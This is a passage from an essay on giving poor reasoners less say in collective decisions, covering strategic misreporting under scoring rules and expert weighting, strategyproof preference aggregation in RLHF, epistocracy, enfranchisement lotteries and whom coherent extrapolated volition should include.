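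Excluding these respondents or counting them for less would penalise them for being assigned a poor or inexperienced interviewer. It could also reduce the influence of a whole city, since each interviewer worked in only one. Comparing respondents only with others who had the same interviewer would remove much of this error, but the comparison is fair only if interviewers were assigned at random. Otherwise, it could hide real differences between one interviewer's respondents and another's.

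## Who gains from misreporting under each treatment?

A poor interviewer can distort a rationality score by accident. People can also distort the score on purpose, or lie about the answers it is based on, if they expect to prefer the result.

Voters can sometimes gain from misreporting however a process treats poor reasoners. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a voting rule that can select any of three or more options is strategyproof, meaning that no voter can ever gain from misreporting, only if it is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins. For example, in a vote between a high barrier, a low barrier and none, someone who prefers the high one may do better by voting for the low one if the high one has no chance. With only two options, a simple majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the option one likes less can only help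 it win. The flood barrier vote has two options, so any reward for lying comes from the treatment of poor reasoners.

The person being judged might manipulate the outcome. A party or residents' association might also coach its members, and whoever designs the test can choose the questions and decide who passes.

### Gaming the score

Suppose coaching adds 0.1 to a person's expected score without improving their reasoning, and measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 around the expected score. The table shows the person's average gain in voting weight. The last column applies the log-odds formula to the expected score and sets negative weights to zero.

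| Expected score before coaching | Cutoff at 0.5 | Weight equal to score | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | Under 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.81 |

Under a cutoff, a party with a small budget would coach only people who score near it. Retakes help the same people. Someone with an expected score of 0.45 has a 31% chance of passing on one attempt and a 67% chance of passing at least once in three.

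If the weight equals the score, everyone gains a little from coaching, so a party would coach as many members as it could. With log-odds weights, the best scorers gain the most from coaching. Raising a member's score from 0.8 to 0.9 adds more weight than a member with a score of 0.65 has in total.

Coaching isn't always manipulation, since a course that teaches people to update their beliefs correctly makes their votes better evidence. Memorising the answers to a test doesn't, but it may produce the same score.

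Coaching can do even more damage when a process estimates informed preferences statistically. In the earlier case of groups X and Y, 14 of the 20 informed members of X supported the policy, so the process estimated support at 70% in X and 55% overall. Suppose opponents of the policy teach four uninformed opponents in X to pass the knowledge test. Then 14 of the 24 seemingly informed members support it, and the estimate falls to 58% in X and 49% overall. Coaching four of the 200 people has reversed the result, although nobody has changed their mind about the policy. If the process simply excluded uninformed people, the same coaching would lower support only from 47.5% to 45.2%. Ahlstrom-Vij's referendum estimates used a knowledge score based on four questions, and a campaign could teach people the answers in minutes.

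People may also benefit from answering fewer questions. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* describes a panel of 11 experts on Lake Erie, one of whom answered only 11 of the 15 seed questions. A shorter test is worse at detecting poor calibration, so this expert would have had an advantage. The analysts removed this advantage by scoring everyone as if there had been 11 questions, which raised another expert's calibration score from 0.66 to 0.76. This adjustment doesn't stop people from skipping the questions they find hardest.

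### Control of the test

A designer who excludes low scorers can remove a whole bloc by moving the cutoff. Suppose 100 people vote 55 to 45 for a proposal, and 25 of them, including 20 supporters, score between 0.50 and 0.55. Raising the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.55 excludes those 25 people, and the proposal loses 35 to 40. If each vote is instead weighted by the voter's score, there is no cutoff to move, though the designer could still choose questions that one side finds harder.

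In the carp study, the best-calibrated expert's weight depended heavily on the cutoff. Going by the published scores, this expert would have had 19% of the weight either with no cutoff or with a cutoff of 0.05, which nine of the 11 experts passed. The optimised cutoff gave this expert all the weight, although two others had higher products of calibration and information. Fixing the optimisation rule in advance at least prevents the analyst from choosing a cutoff to favour a particular expert.

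The analyst also chooses which seed questions to ask and can change a software setting, described by Calleo, that rescales the number of seed questions in the calibration formula. Guidance on the method discourages using this setting to steer results. When Calleo divided the effective number of questions by between 1.25 and 2 in 45 published studies, more than 5% of the optimised weight moved in 29% to 44% of the studies.

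Hanea and Nane recommend several precautions that also make cheating harder. Briefing documents shouldn't contain the answers to seed questions, and specialists who help write the questions shouldn't join the panel. If the answers already exist, experts who take part remotely should answer with a facilitator on a video call. The best seed questions concern facts that nobody will know until after the interviews. Hanea and Nane also want analysts to publish all the questions, which would let outsiders check whether the selection was fair.

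These precautions suit a panel of a dozen professionals. Supervising an entire electorate would be much harder, and the first people to take the test could tell others the questions.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

A designer can also choose a score that people can't expect to raise by lying. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

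Suppose a resident thinks the probability of a flood is 0.2. If her score is the probability she gave to whatever happens, she expects 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 from an honest answer, but 0.8 from claiming that a flood is impossible. The quadratic score removes this temptation. If she gave probability *r* to what happens, she scores

2*r* − *r*² − (1 − *r*)².

She still expects 0.68 from honesty, but only 0.6 from claiming that a flood is impossible.

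A scoring rule that rewards honesty can still give a badly calibrated forecaster the higher score. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) gives the example of two rain forecasters with average quadratic scores of 0.67 and 0.84, of whom the higher scorer is badly calibrated. This can happen if a forecaster is too cautious. Someone who says 80% on days when it always rains, and 20% on equally many days when it never does, averages 0.92, while someone whose 80% and 20% forecasts are followed by rain as often as stated averages 0.68. The cautious forecaster is better at telling wet days from dry ones, but anyone who took the stated probabilities literally would be misled.

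Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, scores whole sets of forecasts. The Classical Model needs its calibration cutoff so that experts do best in the long run by reporting their honest probabilities. Without the cutoff, they could make up for very poor calibration with extremely narrow ranges. If five of ten true answers fall below an expert's ranges and five above, the calibration score is about 6 in 10 billion. Because that is still above zero and the information score has no upper limit, narrow enough ranges could in principle still earn a high weight.

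Cooke notes that an analyst who decides to include everyone only after seeing the scores loses the guarantee. Weights without a cutoff did better in Calleo's simulations, so accuracy and incentives conflict somewhat. Announcing a very low cutoff in advance would be a reasonable compromise.

The guarantee also holds only in the long run. Suppose an expert's belief about each of ten percentages follows a bell curve centred on 50, with a 90% chance that the truth is between 30 and 70. She could exaggerate her confidence by reporting her 80% range, about 34 to 66, as her 90% range. Her expected calibration score would fall from 0.44 to 0.36, but her information score would rise from 0.55 to 0.76. The expected product of the two scores would rise by 12%, and a cutoff of 0.05 would hardly change that. With 100 questions, her overconfidence would probably be detected. If 10, 40, 40 and 10 true answers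 fell in her four intervals, her calibration score would be only 0.03, compared with 0.83 for the same proportions with ten questions.

According to Calleo, critics object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asks whether the weights give experts a positive incentive to report honestly for each variable. The weights don't always do this, because the calibration score only counts how many true answers fall in each interval across the whole set.

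Consider an expert who faces 20 questions about percentages and knows only that every answer is between 1 and 99. He gives the usual 5%, 50% and 95% values for each question:

- On nine questions he states 1, 99 and 99.5, so the truth falls in the second interval.
- On nine others he states 0.5, 1 and 99, so it falls in the third.
- On one he states 99, 99.3 and 99.6, and on the last 0.4, 0.7 and 1, so one truth falls below his range and one above.

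His calibration score is a perfect 1. His information score is about 2.1, almost twice that of someone who honestly states 40, 50 and 60 every time. An analyst reading the answers would notice something wrong, but an automated process scoring thousands of people might not flag it.

A forecaster can answer the seed questions honestly and still misreport on the question that matters. For example, the owner of a construction firm could earn a high weight on the seed questions, then exaggerate the risk of a flood. Hanea and Nane mention mixing the two kinds of question in random order, which would make this harder if the forecaster couldn't tell which answers the analyst would check.

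One version of Cooke's method increases the gain from misreporting because it weights experts separately on each question, according to how precise their answer is. Experts can lower their weight when they know little, but they can also raise it by stating a narrower range than they believe. On a scale from 0 to 100, narrowing an estimate from 30, 50 and 70 to 45, 50 and 55 would more than triple a forecaster's weight on the decisive question. The usual version avoids this by averaging each expert's information scores over the seed questions.

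### Lying about values

Belief correction gives D no reason to lie about the probability of a flood if the town replaces every resident's figure with 0.2 from an outside source. But the town still relies on D to say how much D would lose in a flood. D thinks the probability is 0.02, so D expects to pay 10 for protection worth 2. If D reports a loss of 49 instead of 100, the corrected expected loss is 9.8, below the price of 10, and the town records a vote against. The barrier then fails by 2 to 3 instead of passing by 3 to 2. D believes the lie saved 8 units, but at the correct probability it left D 10 units worse off.

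E could do the same. If both lied, the result would return to the original 1 to 4, undoing the correction. A, B and C have no reason to lie, because they accept the probability of 0.2 and the process records the votes they want. The people with an incentive to lie are those whose votes the correction changes, who understand how it works, and who still reject the new probability.

Residents can again gain by lying about their beliefs if the town pools their own probabilities. When D's and E's beliefs had a weight of 0.3, the average was 0.17 and the barrier passed. If both reported 0 instead of 0.02, the average would fall to 1/6. A would then have nothing to gain from the barrier, and the barrier would fail by 2 to 3.

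Counting votes at least limits how much one lie can change the result. If the town instead added up everyone's expected losses and compared the total with the barrier's cost of 50, D could lower the total from 62 to 42 by claiming to have nothing at risk. A resident who wanted the barrier could claim an enormous loss and outweigh everyone else. A surveyor could check the value of a house, but not how much someone would mind leaving it.

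### What one strategic person can do

Developers face a similar problem when they train AI systems on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called labellers compare pairs of possible outputs. The system uses these comparisons to estimate what each labeller values and learns to behave accordingly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens if labellers answer strategically. In its model, each labeller places some value on each feature of the system's behaviour, and the aim is to maximise average value.

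In one example, the first of two labellers cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Option A provides 1/2 of each feature, while option B provides 3/4 of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both labellers are honest, A wins with a total value of 1 against 3/4. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, A's apparent total falls to 1/2 and B wins, which raises the first labeller's actual value from 1/2 to 3/4.

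A single liar can do far more harm than this. Suppose ten labellers each value option A at 1 and option B at 0, while an eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. B also has a feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeller pretends to value that feature at a little over 10, B wins, and the true total is 0.01 instead of 10. This happens because the liar can claim a preference more than ten times as strong as anyone else's real one. Tighter limits on what one person can report would reduce the harm, but they would also hide real differences in how much people have at stake.

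Preventing all such lies can also greatly reduce total value. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with *k* labellers achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total value, or 10% with ten labellers.

The proof turns the training problem into a vote among *k* labellers. Each labeller values their favourite option at 1, their second choice at almost 1, and everything else at almost 0. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method must either follow one labeller or choose only between two fixed options. If it follows a labeller whose second choice is everyone else's favourite, it picks an option worth about 1 in total instead of one worth almost *k*. If it chooses between two fixed options, both may be nearly worthless to everyone. Choosing at random between such methods doesn't help, because everyone may have a different favourite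 but the same second choice, which would never be picked by following a randomly chosen labeller.

This is a worst case, and many real groups would lose much less. It still rules out a general method that is both strategyproof and close to the best result for everyone.

### Using the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of the labellers' values for each feature. Suppose five labellers value a feature at 1, 2, 6, 7 and 9. The average is 5 and the median is 6. If the last labeller claims 100, the average rises to 23.2 but the median stays at 6. That labeller can only change the median by claiming less than 6, which would lower it, but they want it higher.

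This works if the system can adjust each feature without changing the others. Honesty is then always a best strategy if people can report their values exactly. When the system has to estimate values from comparisons, its errors can let people gain by lying, so the method assumes the worst plausible median for each policy to allow for this uncertainty. The largest possible gain from lying is then roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons would roughly halve it.

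Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that with enough labellers and comparisons, the median approaches the average and so also gets close to the best total value. That is true if values are spread evenly around the average, but not if a minority has much more at stake than everyone else. In the night bus example, the estimated values were 5 for each of the six day workers and 23, 20 and 19 for the three night workers. The median is 5, so a town that used it would reject a bus that costs each person 10, even though the total benefit exceeds the total cost.

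Using the median doesn't stop D from lying, either. The five flood losses are 30, 40, 60, 80 and 100, with a median of 60. At a probability of 0.2, the median resident expects to lose 12, so the town would build the barrier. If D reports 49, the median falls to 49, the expected loss falls to 9.8 and the barrier fails. D's high flood loss would normally be a reason to want the barrier, but D disagrees with the town about the probability and wants the median lower. Taking the median makes honesty safe for people who judge the result the same way the process does, but belief correction is meant for people who judge it differently.

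An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe measuring incentives under a rule that isn't strategyproof by calculating each person's "regret", the most that person could gain by changing their report while everyone else's stays the same. They warn that a computer search may miss the lie that would gain the most, which makes the rule look safer than it is. With belief correction, regret also depends on which belief is used to calculate it. D's regret in the corrected vote is 8 according to D's own belief, but zero at the corrected probability. A designer who used the corrected probability would wrongly conclude that nobody wanted to lie.

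### If a process could read preferences directly

D can gain by lying only because the town relies on what D reports. If a process could observe how much D would mind a flood, D couldn't hide a loss of 100 by reporting 49. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem wouldn't apply, because it concerns rules that depend on what people choose to report. The process could then maximise total value without accepting the loss that strategyproofness can require. Measuring reports more accurately wouldn't be enough, because people could still lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that labellers state their values without noise, but the labellers can still choose to state false ones.

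Inferring preferences from behaviour wouldn't fully prevent misreporting either. If the process judged flood losses by how people protect their homes, D could mislead it by cancelling an insurance policy or leaving furniture in the basement. Doing so is riskier than writing a false number on a form, so fewer people would try it, but the risk might be worth taking if the decision mattered enough.

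Direct reading would also give more power to whoever designs the process. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes, so any method that infers values from behaviour needs assumptions about how people reason. A designer could choose assumptions that turn D's no into a yes, and D would have no report to cite as proof that the process got it wrong. Showing people the values recorded for them and letting them object would help expose such tampering, but it would also give D another chance to say 49.

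## Is it fair to give poor reasoners less say, or none?

A designer who could read everyone's preferences directly would still have to decide how much each person's should count. In the flood barrier vote, a cutoff gives D and E no share of the total weight and A, B and C a third each. Weighting D and E at 0.3 each gives them about 8% each and A, B and C about 28% each. Belief correction leaves all five residents with 20% each.

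D and E would pay two-fifths of the barrier's cost and, at the correct probability, face 58% of the expected damage without it. It is hard to justify their exclusion to them. But A has a complaint too. A read the gauge correctly and would gain from the barrier, yet goes without it because D and E misread the gauge.

### Arguments for unequal votes

John Stuart Mill proposed plural voting in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Every eligible citizen would have a vote, and people with a better education or a more skilled occupation would have more than one. Mulligan, in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, reads Mill as arguing, at least in part, that this would lead to better decisions. Plural voting is a kind of reliability weight. Giving D and E one vote each and their neighbours three and a third sounds kinder than weighting D and E at 0.3, but it produces the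 same shares.

Jason Brennan argues for restricted suffrage, under which only competent people vote. His argument, as Kogelmann (2022) describes it in *Finding the Epistocrats*, begins with juries. A defendant has a right not to face jurors who ignore the evidence, reason irrationally, can't follow the case, are prejudiced or have taken bribes. Voters can fail in the same five ways, and their decisions also bind other people. Brennan concludes that everyone has a right to a competent electorate, which he calls the competence principle. To protect this right, he suggests an exam for voters, such as the United States citizenship test or the economics and political science exams that American school pupils take for university credit.

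This argument helps A, who suffers from other people's mistakes. But jurors decide someone else's fate. A court that dismisses a biased juror loses a poor source of evidence and takes nothing from the juror, whose interests were never supposed to count. Excluding D, by contrast, takes away D's claim to protection, and it doesn't help A, because the barrier still doesn't pass. The barrier does pass if D's beliefs are corrected, so the competence principle supports correcting D at least as much as excluding D.

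Mulligan opposes exclusion and doubts that anyone knows what to put in a voting exam. He asks how examiners should judge someone with a doctorate in economics who can't find Iraq on a map. He also points out that American literacy tests, which officials made impossibly hard and gave only to Black citizens, have left many people unwilling to consider such exams.

Mulligan would keep everyone's vote and weight it by the log-odds formula. The election authority would record how each person voted and estimate their reliability by comparing these records, much as Dawid and Skene's method does for labellers. In his simulation of 11 elections with seven voters, equal votes picked the right option six times and the estimated weights picked it every time. This was only one run, and one voter who happened to be right every time had nearly half of the total weight, counting negative weights as positive.

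Mulligan says that scaling the weights so that the least able voter has a weight of 1 would give everyone at least one vote. That works only if every weight is positive. In his example, three of the seven voters had negative estimated weights, which is worse for them than exclusion because it reverses their votes. Because the method assumes that all voters want the same thing, it could also treat people with unusual interests as incompetent, as agreement scores did with the night workers. Mulligan sets aside whether unequal votes are just, and says he doesn't know whether his system would work better than equal votes in practice.

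### Reasons that everyone could accept

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people may know better than others how to govern, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He argues that political power requires a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view (roughly, all reasonable ones). Reasonable people will disagree about who is wiser, so a system that gives more power to the wise fails this requirement. Equal votes don't require anyone to accept that somebody else is a better judge.

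A town with a cutoff would have to justify both its test and its passing score to D. With graded weights, it would also have to justify how much less each person counts, such as why D's weight is 0.3 and not 0.6. Each judgement would have milder consequences, but there would be more judgements to dispute.

If the town corrects everyone's beliefs to the same probability, it doesn't have to compare people. It only has to defend its interpretation of the gauge, and good records of past floods should persuade most reasonable people. Few political questions have such records. On the effects of immigration, for example, people could disagree about which experts to choose as much as they would about which voters to choose. Enlightened preference voting also relies on a knowledge test, so it has some of the same problems as a cutoff.

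To address the worry about comparing people, Mulligan suggests that the government keep the weights secret. Nobody could work out their own weight without the records of millions of other voters, so nobody could boast about it. But secrecy doesn't meet Estlund's requirement, because D would still have less say and would have no explanation to accept or challenge.

### Who fails the tests

Unequal treatment is also harder to accept when it falls mainly on people who are already disadvantaged, as exclusion from health surveys tended to.

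In *Health literacy and logical inconsistencies in valuations of hypothetical health states*, Al Sayah, Johnson and colleagues (2017) studied 1,209 participants in Canada's EQ-5D-5L survey. The researchers counted participants as inconsistent if they valued a very mild health state no higher than the worst possible state, or no higher than most of the states that were logically worse than it. Eleven percent were inconsistent. After adjustment for other differences, people with inadequate health literacy were 2.2 times as likely to be inconsistent (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.0). People who had trouble reading or understanding health information were more likely to be inconsistent, but people who lacked confidence in filling in medical forms were not.

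Only 7% of the sample had inadequate health literacy. If the adjusted figure also holds for the unadjusted rates, excluding everyone who answered inconsistently would remove about a fifth of this group and a tenth of everyone else. The group's share of the sample would fall from 7% to about 6%. The change is small, but it comes from a lenient test that most people passed. Al Sayah and colleagues recommend explaining the tasks better or using simpler ones, which would help people answer instead of excluding them.

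A voting exam would probably change the electorate much more. Brennan expects that if the United States introduced one now, those who passed would be disproportionately white, well-off, educated, employed and male. Mulligan cites research showing that formal education is the strongest predictor of political knowledge, so an exam would tend to reduce the influence of people who had fewer chances to study.

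Equal voting rights don't produce equal influence. Kogelmann reports that 70.9% of eligible white voters and 58.4% of eligible non-white voters took part in the 2020 US election. But he argues that the right to vote protects even people who don't use it, because politicians know that a group they mistreat could turn out next time. People who lose the vote because they fail an exam lose this protection. A group whose votes have a weight of 0.3 keeps some of it, but needs more than three times as many voters to pose the same threat. If a process estimates what people would prefer if they were informed, a group's protection depends on whether its informed members share the group's grievance.

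### The demographic objection

A skewed electorate may also make worse decisions. Estlund raised this demographic objection to Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes. Education might correlate with race or class, and with prejudices that make educated people worse judges of some questions. Even if a designer adjusted the votes to give each race and class its proper share, educated people might differ from others in harmful ways that nobody had identified.

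Brennan replies that people mostly vote for what they think is good for the country, so those who passed the exam wouldn't simply favour themselves. Kogelmann checked the studies Brennan cites and found that they don't show people voting morally. In some, party loyalty or racial intolerance explained people's views better than self-interest did. Other research did find self-interest during California's tax revolt, when people with higher tax bills were more likely to support tax cuts and public employees were more likely to oppose them.

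Ingham and Wiens argue in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* that the problem can arise without prejudice or self-interest. They compare political knowledge to statins, which lower the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people at high risk. In the same way, knowledge could make each person a better voter even though knowledgeable people vote worse on average than everyone else. This would happen if whatever led them to learn about politics also made them worse judges. Party loyalists, for example, may follow the news closely but believe only what suits their side.

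Suppose half of an electorate is partisan and the other half has little interest in politics. A knowledge test passes 70% of the partisans and 10% of the others. Without the knowledge it tests, 35% of the partisans and 60% of the others would vote for the better option. The knowledge raises each of these shares by 10 percentage points.

| Treatment | Support for the better option |
|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 51.5% |
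| Exclude those who fail | 48.1% |
| Weight of 0.3 for those who fail | 49.9% |
| Correct to full knowledge, ignoring partisanship | 48.1% |
| Correct to full knowledge, allowing for partisanship | 57.5% |

The cutoff reverses the result because seven-eighths of the people who pass are partisans. The graded weight does less damage, and any weight above a third would leave the better option with a majority. Correction does as badly as the cutoff if the model treats everyone as the same kind of voter, but much better than equal voting if the model accounts for partisanship.

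This helps explain a disagreement about enlightened preference voting, which Brennan also calls government by simulated oracle. López-Guerra says in *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery* that it escapes the demographic objection, while Ingham and Wiens say it doesn't. Groups that the designer measures, such as poor or minority voters, keep their share, but unmeasured differences can still bias the result.

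Ingham and Wiens conclude that there is no reason to expect exclusion to improve decisions, and therefore no reason to take it seriously as a practical proposal, though they don't claim it would make decisions worse. Their conclusion is slightly too strong. If knowledge helps, and the other differences are as likely to help as to harm, then selecting knowledgeable people should help on average. The objection is much stronger if the other differences tend to be harmful, but the evidence on that is mixed. Kogelmann cites reviews that found that the most knowledgeable voters tend to be more partisan, while Mulligan cites a study linking education with less racism.

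The objection also has limits. Ingham and Wiens accept that engineers should choose between bridge designs, because an engineer's class or politics has little effect on which design they think is stronger, and a panel can exclude anyone with a conflict of interest. The same reasoning justifies a town in choosing good forecasters to estimate the probability of a flood, but not in restricting the vote on the barrier to them.

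### Excluding people by lottery

López-Guerra proposes a way to exclude people without judging any of them. Before each election, an "enfranchisement lottery" would select a random sample of citizens, and only they could vote in it. They would first learn about the options, perhaps by discussing the candidates in small groups. A large sample would closely resemble the whole population, differing mainly in being better informed.

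If the flood town picked one of its five residents by lottery and taught that person to read the gauge, each resident would have a 20% chance of making the decision. The barrier would have a 60% chance of passing, because it would pass if the lottery picked A, D or E. A larger sample makes the result depend much less on luck. In a big town where 60% of people would support the barrier once informed, a random sample of 501 would almost always have a majority in favour.

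López-Guerra compares the lottery to letting randomly chosen people live as billionaires for a day. They wouldn't become anyone's superiors, since they would soon return to ordinary life and anyone might be next. He acknowledges that voters' choices last longer than a day of luxury, but he thinks non-voters could still see themselves as equals, because the others got a vote only by chance. The lottery comes much closer than an exam to meeting Estlund's requirement, since nobody has to accept that someone else is wiser.

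It also avoids the demographic objection if everyone selected takes part. In the example with partisans, 57.5% of a large sample would support the better option after learning what the test covers. Ingham and Wiens point out that full participation may require compulsion or generous pay. They also criticise Brennan's version, which adds an exam after the training, because partisans might work harder to pass and so bring back the original bias.

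Brennan doubts that a few days of training could teach people enough, since many students still don't understand basic microeconomics after a semester. López-Guerra replies that voters need to know what a policy is likely to do, but not why. Parents can decide well about a child's brain surgery by consulting several neurologists, without becoming neurologists. He suggests having 50 randomly chosen economics professors rate each candidate's economic proposals. This is a good answer for factual questions with broad expert agreement, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever decides which experts to ask and what to tell the voters. López-Guerra accepts that in some countries the risk of manipulation could be a reason to prefer universal suffrage.

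### Whom should coherent extrapolated volition include?

Similar questions arise for Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. He feared that programmers who weighted people by wisdom would be ruling by proxy. According to Arbital, a programmer who extrapolated only their friends' volition would also be guilty of "being jerks to everyone else".

Arbital also gives a practical reason to include everyone. Suppose Alice and Bob each want the machine to follow their own extrapolated wishes. Before anyone knows the results, Alice can't persuade other people to choose her over Bob unless they think her wishes are closer to theirs. Including everyone is the obvious compromise. That compromise may be a good way to get agreement among people who can influence the project, but it wouldn't protect people with no bargaining power if the others could agree without them, so their inclusion has to rest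 on fairness.

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for starting by extrapolating the wishes of a select group, such as Nobel Prize winners in the sciences, rather than those of all humanity together, each person separately, or just one person. Scanning billions of brains might be impossible, and some people would refuse. Similar people would also disagree less, so their extrapolated wishes would have less spread and muddle. The author thinks that the unfairness of leaving most people out matters very little compared with the happiness and suffering at stake, and that the first group's wishes might lead the machine to include everyone later.

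Several readers disagreed. One replied that Nobel winners differ from other people mainly in intelligence, and extrapolation already involves working out what people would want if they were smarter. Being a great scientist also isn't good evidence of being a good person. Others worried that people with similar backgrounds and large egos would share the same faults, and suggested a random sample if including everyone was impractical. A random sample of 1,000 people would almost certainly include someone who held any given view shared by 1% of humanity, but it would have a 37% chance of missing a view held by one person in a thousand.

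The author's best reply is that extrapolation might work badly, in which case it would be safer to start with people who already reason well. But if extrapolation can't fix everyone's mistakes, it may not fix the select group's either, and a group of similar people is less likely to include anyone who would object to those mistakes. If extrapolation works well, it supplies the missing knowledge and reasoning, so excluding poor reasoners would remove only their values.

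### The strongest complaint about each treatment

People who fall just below a cutoff can complain that others almost identical to them have a full vote, perhaps only because of measurement error. A defender of the cutoff could reply with López-Guerra's point that competence for a task can be all or nothing. A professional mathematician is no better qualified to add single-digit numbers than anyone who can do it reliably. If a task works like that, people just above the cutoff can do it, unlike those just below.

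This reply is convincing for a driving test, but there is no obvious score for updating or calibration at which people suddenly become able to judge a policy. Voting ages also treat similar people differently, since someone a day too young has no vote. But almost everyone eventually reaches voting age, whereas some people might fail a reasoning test all their lives.

With graded weights, people can complain that the state has officially ranked them. The best reply draws on López-Guerra's distinction between lacking knowledge and lacking the ability to acquire it. Telling D that D misread a gauge is much less insulting than telling D that D could never learn to read one. A weight would be easier to accept if it applied to one question and D could raise it by learning. It would be easier still to accept if it applied only to D's probability estimate and left D's vote at full weight.

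Under correction, D can complain that other people are speaking for D. Yudkowsky takes this complaint seriously when people claim to act on behalf of a friend, Fred. He says that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too ready to interfere for their own good. He thinks machines need different precautions, but his concern about people applies to a town council.

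A defender of correction can answer that the town is using D's own values, and that counting the original vote would make D 10 units worse off. The town can also show D the gauge records and ask again, and if D then votes yes, nobody has to correct the vote on D's behalf.

If D still votes no, the town has to choose between D's present judgement and D's interests. If it accepts D's no but corrects E's vote, the barrier fails by 2 to 3, leaving the five residents worse off by an expected 12 units in total. D bears 10 of those units. The other four lose only 2 between them, because B and C save more by not paying for the barrier than they expect to lose in a flood. Respecting D's refusal is reasonable, since D would bear most of the loss from being wrong. The case for overruling D would be much stronger if most of the danger were to other people's houses.
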